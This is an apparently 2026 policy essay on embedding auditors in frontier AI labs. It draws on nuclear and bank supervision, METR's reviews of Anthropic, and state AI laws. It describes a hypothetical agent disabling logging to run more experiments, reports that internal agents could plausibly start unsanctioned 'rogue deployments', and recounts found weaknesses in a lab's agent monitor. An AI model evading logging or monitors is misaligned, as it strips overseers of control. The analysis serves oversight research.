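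A government official who can halt an experiment is a supervisor, and fits the definition of an embedded auditor so long as they also watch the research. The September paper lists supervision among the ways to obtain visibility, but a supervisor of the kind Wills describes can also delay and forbid things. A government that picked "supervise" from the list would therefore take on some of the powers to constrain research that Chan and colleagues discuss separately, along with the risk of abuse they warn about. An official with the power to halt experiments may also be reluctant to report that one they allowed was a mistake.

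Finally, an AI system could do the monitoring. Agents produce so much text that some AI will have to, and Brundage and colleagues want to automate audit procedures wherever feasible. They also suggest that AI could summarize material too sensitive for an auditor to see. Whether the monitor is independent depends on who runs it. It is one of the auditor's tools if an outside auditor controls it and answers for the results. If the lab chooses the monitor, sets its thresholds and receives its alerts, this is internal oversight, however good the monitor is. A monitor that runs on the lab's own model might also share the blind spots of the agents it watches, so the auditor should at least read a random sample of the logs without the monitor's help.

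### A week in which a lab widens an agent's permissions

Suppose a lab's research agent can propose experiments, but a person must approve each one. On Monday, a manager suggests letting the agent launch experiments without approval, up to a daily compute limit. Engineers change the settings on Tuesday. On Thursday, the agent switches off a logging step that uses compute so that it can fit more experiments under the limit. By Friday, its output has doubled, and managers decide to give every team's agents the same permission.

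If a lab widens the permissions of a model it already uses internally, an evaluator who tested the model before deployment would not learn of the change. The model itself is the same, so nobody asks for a new test. A rule could require a new test by treating wider permissions as a new deployment, but someone would have to decide which of a lab's many small changes count as one.

A periodic auditor who arrived in March could compare Monday's decision with the lab's written policy, interview the manager, notice the missing logs and report whether the lab had broken its own rules. By then the agents would have been running experiments unsupervised for months, and some of the evidence would not exist.

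Continuous monitoring could detect Tuesday's change if it covered permission settings. If the lab held a certificate that assumed human approval, the auditor could suspend the certificate the same day. Thursday's stop in logging is harder to catch, because a poorly designed monitor would treat the missing logs as a lack of activity instead of raising an alarm.

A resident supervisor might hear about the plan on Monday, before it was carried out. They could ask which safety steps the agent would be able to change and tell the lab not to let it change logging. On Friday they could delay the extension to other teams until someone had reviewed the week's experiments. But they might equally have been in a different meeting on Monday and missed the plan. A large lab makes many such decisions, and a small team of officials has to guess which ones matter.

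A private auditor stationed at the lab could learn as much as the supervisor, and just as soon, but would have to persuade someone else to act. A good contract would let the auditor go straight to the board, and a good law would let them call the regulator. Without either, they could only record what they saw in a report that the lab would read first.

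## Evidence from nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

The two American agencies that Chan and colleagues name as models for embedded auditors supervise companies as well as audit them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) stations full-time examiners at the largest national banks. Research on banks and factories suggests that close oversight can improve companies' behavior. But a reactor in Ohio came dangerously close to an accident in 2002 and a large California bank collapsed in 2023, both under regulators' supervision.

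### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC created the job of resident inspector in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022. Some came from the Navy's nuclear program, some from the industry, and others straight from college. All must pass an examination by a qualification board. According to the NRC's current manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a site with one or two reactors has two inspectors and a site with three reactors has three.

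On a typical day, an inspector at a nuclear plant might read the operators' log in the control room, watch workers test a pump and ask employees whether anything worries them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the plant to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees." The plant must also provide an office where inspectors can talk in private. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want similar access from AI labs, but nuclear inspectors have it by law.

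Inspectors check only small samples of the plant's work, which they choose by risk instead of at random. They also have to inspect at unexpected times, and each site should get at least 50 hours of inspection a year at night, on weekends or on holidays. Plants report performance indicators every three months, and the NRC publishes these along with its inspection reports. The NRC therefore already combines regular indicators with people on site, both of which the September paper proposes for AI.

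An inspector who finds a serious fault tells the plant's operators and NRC managers, who decide whether to penalize the company. The NRC grades findings by color, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. Anything worse than green generally brings extra inspections. The plant must fix minor faults through its own procedures, and the NRC tells inspectors not to track them, apart from a half-yearly review of trends. This saves effort but depends on someone recognizing which faults are minor. For example, the first note that an OpenAI agent left for other agents, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably have looked minor.

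The inspectors are government employees, but the NRC bills the plant for their hours. The plant doesn't choose its inspectors, which avoids the worst problem with private auditors. But it saves money when they work fewer hours, so the industry has a reason to lobby for cuts.

### Examiners at large banks

The OCC had more than 2,000 examiners in 2020. An examiner-in-charge and a team supervise each midsize or large bank day to day. By law, examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. They rate its capital, loans, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market changes.

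The OCC's handbook *Large Bank Supervision* (2018) tells examiners to use their own judgment and to make banks correct weaknesses before they affect the bank's condition. An examiner usually starts with a written criticism that the bank's board has to address. If the bank does not respond, the OCC can issue formal orders, impose fines or remove executives. Wills wants AI supervisors to have this kind of discretion. That discretion also depends on who runs the agency. In March 2025, the OCC deleted reputation risk from the handbook, so examiners lost a category of concern without any change in the law.

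Banks fund the OCC through compulsory fees. Unlike a nuclear plant, a bank can change its regulator by switching from a national to a state charter, and the OCC then loses the income. The OCC therefore has an incentive to keep banks happy, though a weaker one than a private auditor has with its clients.

### Whether close oversight changes conduct

Regulators tend to spend the most time on the companies that worry them most, so a simple comparison could make supervision seem to cause trouble. Three well-known studies avoid this problem in different ways.

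In each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, supervisors give extra attention to the largest few banks, even if those banks would be unremarkable in a district with bigger ones. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses records of supervisors' hours to compare these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, but they grew as fast as the others and were as profitable. The comparison could be misleading if being one of the biggest banks in a district makes managers more cautious for reasons unrelated to supervision.

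In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden loss of supervision. In 1983, the office that oversaw savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. About three-quarters of its supervisory staff stayed behind, and the number of examinations fell by about a third. The associations then took more risk than similar institutions elsewhere, and the eventual failures were expensive. The 1986 collapse in oil prices also hurt the region badly and could explain many of the failures, but it could not explain the riskier lending two years earlier.

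The study most relevant to private auditors is a randomized trial in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. For one common pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

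The trial covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the pollution limit. Their factories cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most. Because the researchers combined these changes, the trial can't show which one mattered most, but it does show that auditors with the same training can produce honest or worthless reports depending on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work.

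More inspection is not always better, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second Gujarat experiment, in which the same four economists doubled the number of government inspections at some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance hardly improved. They estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator's own staff reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because the staff had some idea where the worst polluters were. This supports the NRC's practice of choosing samples by risk, at least for regulators who already know where problems are likely, which an auditor new to an AI lab would not.

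These studies support giving supervisors enough time and making auditors independent of the companies they audit. None of them tests whether auditors should be based inside the company. The case for that rests more on experience, which is mixed.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

A regulator can fail to see a problem, judge how serious it is, or act on it, and the NRC failed in all three ways at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio.

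The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick remained at that spot, and it was never meant to hold the pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

The hole was hard to see because it lay under insulation and dried acid. The company had also given the NRC false information about its inspections of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. But there had been signs for several years. Acid deposits had built up on the lid, and rust clogged some air filters in days instead of the usual weeks. According to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, NRC inspectors at the plant knew of several of these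 signs but did not recognize their significance. An internal NRC task force also concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had.

The failure to act came last. In August 2001, the NRC warned plants of this type about cracks that could cause leaks. Davis-Besse wanted to wait for its next planned shutdown, in March. NRC staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down by the end of December, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. The NRC's Inspector General later found that the staff had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The agency's chairman disputed the finding.

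More access would not have helped much with the second and third failures. Inspectors could go almost anywhere in the plant, and the rust was in plain sight.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's main supervisor was the Federal Reserve, not the OCC, but the two agencies use similar methods and the same ratings. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly with technology companies' deposits, which were too large for federal insurance to cover. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

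Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure that April. The supervisory mistakes it describes were mainly errors of judgment. Barr found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. They had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in three successive yearly examinations, but issued no formal criticism of them until November 2022. They had also rated its management satisfactory for years.

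Supervisors were slow to make the bank fix the problems they did recognize. It had 31 open criticisms when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In the summer of 2022, supervisors lowered its management rating and started to prepare an enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished when the bank collapsed about seven months later. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions and to reduce the burden on banks. Barr partly blamed a change of policy under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected that explanation.

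An embedded auditor at an AI lab would mainly address the first of the three failures, because the auditor could see more. At Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank, regulators already had much of the important information, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. A government that wants embedded auditors therefore also needs people who can recognize a serious finding, and a rule setting how fast they must respond.

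### Keeping inspectors independent

An inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to trust them too much. A good deal of evidence supports this, though not all of it points to corruption or hopes of a better job.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors seemed to be more lenient partly because they cared more about the local economy and had fewer resources. The study found no sign that they hoped for jobs in banking. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 factory inspections for global brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before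 or if the factory was paying for the audit. On repeat visits, the auditors might have grown lenient, or the factories might have improved.

In a more blatant case, Senate investigators reported in 2004 that the OCC's examiner-in-charge at Riggs Bank had advised against formal action over the bank's weak money-laundering controls, and had then gone to work for the bank. Congress responded by making senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have supervised. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar cooling-off periods for people who move between AI auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction.

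The nuclear and banking agencies have tried several other remedies:

- **Rotation.** The OCC periodically moves its examiners-in-charge to other banks. A nuclear inspector can stay at one plant for at most ten years, and normally cannot return.
- **Work elsewhere.** The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, so that they have something to compare their own plant with.
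- **Checks by managers.** NRC managers are supposed to watch each inspector at work every year and record how objective they are.
- **Social distance.** The NRC discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees, even though they usually live in the same community.
- **Moving out.** International regulators who reviewed the OCC at its own request recommended taking resident examiners out of the biggest banks, as American Banker reported. The OCC's handbook still has examiners working there full time.

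Until 2025, nuclear inspectors had to leave a plant after seven years. Hanson (2025) argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that this mandatory rotation made the posts hard to fill. The NRC raised the limit to ten years for that reason, as Safford (2025) recorded in *Staff Requirements*. The agency accepted a greater risk that inspectors would get too close to a plant so that it could fill the posts more easily. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) has also reported that the agency's guidance on tours and objectivity is inconsistent.

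Oversight can weaken even when every inspector stays independent. In March 2026, the NRC (2026) approved changes that will cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, although each plant will keep its two resident inspectors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut by citing the plants' better performance and how few problems some inspections find. That reasoning may be right, but few findings could also mean that plants behave well because they expect inspectors, or that inspectors are missing problems, as they did at Davis-Besse.

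One of the cuts affects the team inspections that check how well a plant handles its own problem reports. According to the NRC, these inspections will have two fewer inspectors and take place only every three years. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that after 2028, NRC staff will observe one mock attack that the plant conducts itself. A September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly considered the combined effect of its many changes on safety and independent oversight.

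### How well the comparison fits AI labs

The comparison is weakest on technical standards. A reactor's license sets limits that an inspector can check, and the license for Davis-Besse allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel wall. Banks must hold a minimum level of capital. Even the Gujarat auditors could compare a measurement with a legal limit. AI has few settled safety standards, so an embedded auditor would often have to argue that something was dangerous without a broken rule to point to. Bank examiners do this routinely, but such arguments can easily drag on, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

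AI research also changes much faster than a nuclear plant. The hole at Davis-Besse took years to form, which gave inspectors many chances to notice it. The NRC tries to have an inspector at each site from Monday to Friday, and tolerates gaps of up to three working days. The attack on Hugging Face took three days, including a weekend. Spending seven months on an enforcement agreement would be even less adequate, because software quality nearly quadruples in that time in the September paper's example of an intelligence explosion. Embedded auditors would need automatic alerts and the power to ask for an immediate pause, or quick access to someone who has that power.

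Because there are few frontier labs, a government would need few auditors. Ten in each of five labs would be 50, a third as many as the NRC's resident inspectors. But with so few companies, auditors would have little to compare. The NRC can warn dozens of plants about a fault it has found in one, and the bank studies relied on large numbers of similar institutions. Rotating auditors between labs would also be awkward, because the labs are direct competitors.

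The NRC also has a better supply of experts. It can recruit from the Navy and train people on technology that has changed little in decades, yet it reported that seven of its resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025. AI has no equivalent of the Navy to recruit from, since most people who know how a frontier lab works are employed by one. A long cooling-off period would exclude many of the best candidates or leave them with outdated knowledge.

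Governments would have to choose between the openness of nuclear inspection and the secrecy of bank examination. The NRC publishes most of its inspection results, so journalists, local residents and Congress can question its judgment. Bank examiners' ratings and criticisms are confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run on a bank. AI labs would probably demand something closer to the banking model to protect their trade secrets and avoid publicizing weaknesses that attackers could use. But under that model, outsiders cannot tell whether the supervisors are doing their job. The public learned about Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open criticisms only after the bank failed.

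## What outside reviewers have found inside AI labs

Several frontier labs let outsiders examine their internal work in 2026. The reviews are the closest thing so far to a trial of embedded auditing, though an imperfect one because the labs could limit what the reviewers saw and published. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, did much of this work. Its most relevant review, at Anthropic, examined how much AI is speeding up AI research, a question Chan and colleagues want governments to answer.

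### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. METR staff had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data.

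METR's team saw far more than labs publish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. METR also studied staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

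However, Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR worked from the company's records and what employees told it. This is probably closest to the second of four levels on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, at which an auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

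### How METR estimated the pace

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. To date an unreleased model, it used the day the model became available to most Anthropic employees.

Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting increase in pace more plausible. This matters because a faster trend, unlike a single jump, keeps adding to the lead.

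METR's figures measure different things:

| Speed compared with before | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores in METR's main analysis |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same growth under other reasonable assumptions |
| 1.4 times | Growth when the analysis includes models from all developers |
| About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgment, which also draws on evidence it could not publish |
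| About 12 times | How much faster Anthropic staff felt they worked with the best internal model |

The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption produces most of the spread in the second row. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

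METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is not real.

The range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace is METR's judgment, not a statistical interval. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near either end, and its team was not unanimous about the central estimate. A year of work at Anthropic would produce what used to take about 16 months at the low end of the range and three years at the high end. These figures apply to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the answer. Progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which research to pursue, could be slower.

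### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure about everything else. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff disagreed on the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right, since a lab can hire more people and also give them better tools.

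If progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. If the effects of the causes multiply, the figure is about 1.7, which is what *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses.

Individual researchers must be getting a much bigger boost than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this review or see the unredacted version, estimates the size of the boost in three steps:

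1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better software. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. Compute is still growing at its old rate, so software has to supply three times as much as before to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better software takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery without extra compute takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
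3. Because of diminishing returns, the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. She arrives at roughly tenfold.

The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported, but this is weak confirmation because the staff figure comes from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the second step. If labor contributed only a third as much as everything together, instead of half, the same reasoning would require between 8 and 27 times the labor even before discoveries got harder.

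METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life." It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The report led Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, to make a large revision to their forecasts. They all now expect that AI able to replace a lab's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Previously, the member who expected the fastest progress gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The report's strongest evidence is missing from the public version.

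### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR had access to the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

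The public statement was literally true of that indicator. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and readers could easily have assumed the company was well short of a doubling. METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who could check only whether the published sentence was true might have approved it.

Anthropic uses the factor of two as a warning sign. According to Cotra's summary of the company's policy, for the warning sign to apply, capabilities must be progressing, or about to progress, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs.

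In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is supposed to give warning before the danger arrives. A lab could be improving its models at twice the old rate while its current models are still too limited to cause a catastrophe.

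Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. After the company's securities filing about the threshold, White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, told a British parliamentary committee on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions about the acceleration. Reasonable people could still dispute Cotra's view that the company has already crossed the threshold. METR measured the speed-up against March 2024 to October 2025, and if Anthropic was unusually slow in that period, its pace may not be double its earlier best. An acceleration of 1.7 or 1.8 times from AI alone would also fall short if the policy, which Anthropic currently interprets itself, requires AI to account for the whole doubling.

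METR had much less information when it last reviewed this subject, in May. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no." METR added that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

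METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original February report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also mentions non-public material, such as Anthropic's internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. By the autumn, METR could examine measurements from training itself and had less need to ask people how useful they found AI.

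### Misalignment and weak monitoring

A faster pace of research would be less worrying if labs could reliably detect and stop AI agents that misbehave. METR studied this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered the month from February 16, 2026. It published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the pilot in May 2026.

METR tested the companies' most capable internal models. It could read the models' written reasoning, and the companies told it how they used the models in their own work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

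Public documents would have given that conclusion much weaker support. Outsiders can measure what a released model can do, but the risk also depends on what internal models can access and who monitors them. An outside group can also study several competing labs at once, which no lab would let its competitors do.

METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21, soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A permanent auditor could check the fixes without another invitation, which a visiting team would need.

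On October 20, METR published its review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

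Anthropic had been fairly open about its failures. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, includes headings about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and about training directly on misaligned behavior. But METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

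METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. But by its November estimate, those capabilities are now improving about twice as fast, so a review of July's models could soon be out of date. Reassurance based on better safeguards would last longer.

### What a lab can withhold

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November reports without METR's agreement. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about the acceleration. The removed material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed these subjects in a table, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without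 revealing sensitive information.

As a result, the public can examine the AECI analysis but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR. Publishing that evidence might not settle the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also quite unsure how to put it together. Outside experts might therefore have read it differently.

Anthropic says it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one lab doubled its pace might help others do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

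The same reason is less convincing when the reader is a public authority that could keep the material confidential. A House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was too sensitive. The committee therefore knew what METR had concluded but could not judge whether it was right. White accepted that withholding the information makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

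Redactions were much less important in the May report on four companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the use of non-public evidence, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since a lab can admit that its agents need better monitoring without helping a competitor much, but data on research speed are close to central to its business. If so, voluntary publication will work worst for the information that most interests Chan and colleagues.

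A lab's consent also affects which questions an auditor can answer. Midway through the November assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. The omission is especially unfortunate because a lab that says it takes safety seriously should be willing to show how much compute it uses for safety. A government with a legal right to the figures could have insisted on seeing them.

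METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR deserves credit for disclosing all of this, but it still has an incentive to stay on good terms with the labs. Auditors in the Gujarat pollution trial became more accurate when the factories no longer chose or paid them. METR has dealt with the payment problem, but it still needs a lab's permission to get access.

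Even so, access is growing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require some redactions, so the arrangement expands what METR can learn more than what it can share.

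### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that what OpenAI said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement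 on safety.

The public record doesn't settle who is right. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share a document they were supposed to protect. A company can also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against employees who embarrass it. To decide between these, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what their instructions were, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

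Whatever happened, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. METR's interviews at Anthropic were useful partly because staff disagreed about what had caused the acceleration. An auditor who hears only from people who are confident that management approves will learn less. Written rules on what staff may share would help employees, who could follow them, and companies, which could show when someone had broken them. Even if an AI lab gave evaluators a private room for interviews, as nuclear plants must, it would still need to promise not to punish people for answering honestly.

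### Whether there is anything to audit yet

Cotra raised a more basic objection in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An auditor normally checks a claim against a standard, and in her view AI companies have not made claims precise enough to check.

She is most concerned that people could lose control of AI. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an advanced system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could confirm that a company ran a test and reported the score correctly without learning whether the model is safe. She adds that no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions about this risk.

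Her objection is weaker when applied to claims about the speed of research. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research was specific enough for METR to check, and the check revealed something useful. The disagreement was partly about which baseline to use and how much of the change to attribute to AI, but people can define both, which they can't yet do for a model's motives. A government could therefore start by auditing claims about speed while researchers work on better ways to measure alignment.

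One reply to Cotra is that auditors need access before standards exist, because that access is how people learn what the standards should be. As a small example, METR criticized the February staff survey and recommended a larger sample, different framing, more detailed answer options and evidence that would give earlier warning. Another lab could adopt all of these recommendations.

Cotra largely agrees with this reply. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for creative ways to test them. She objects to treating this work as verification before the basic facts are known. She also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that companies can copy each other's safety methods, independent scientists can help set standards, and everyone can judge whether the investigators did a good job.

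She considers the Hugging Face investigation a reasonably good example. METR didn't publish its prompts or code, but she thinks a careful reader of the report could interpret the events about as well as she could. The November assessment falls well short of that. METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

This limits how far access alone can lead to standards. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If another lab shared its benchmark scores, a team there could repeat METR's analysis of scores but not the rest of its work, because Anthropic has not let METR say which measurements it found most informative.

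## What American law already requires

METR could look inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it. But two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large AI developers to tell a state office about some of the risks of using AI internally. Neither law requires a lab to report how much of its research is done by AI. The federal government has focused on models that companies are about to release.

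### The companies that state law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no lab has had to file anything under it yet. The amendments made it much more like SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

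Both laws apply to "frontier developers," those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Because coverage starts with training, a lab can't avoid these laws by keeping its models internal. But the revenue test leaves a loophole. A startup that raised $5 billion, sold nothing, and spent all the money on automated research would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or report on its internal use of AI. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

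The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A research model that runs on servers elsewhere and has no users in New York might be exempt.

### What large developers have to disclose

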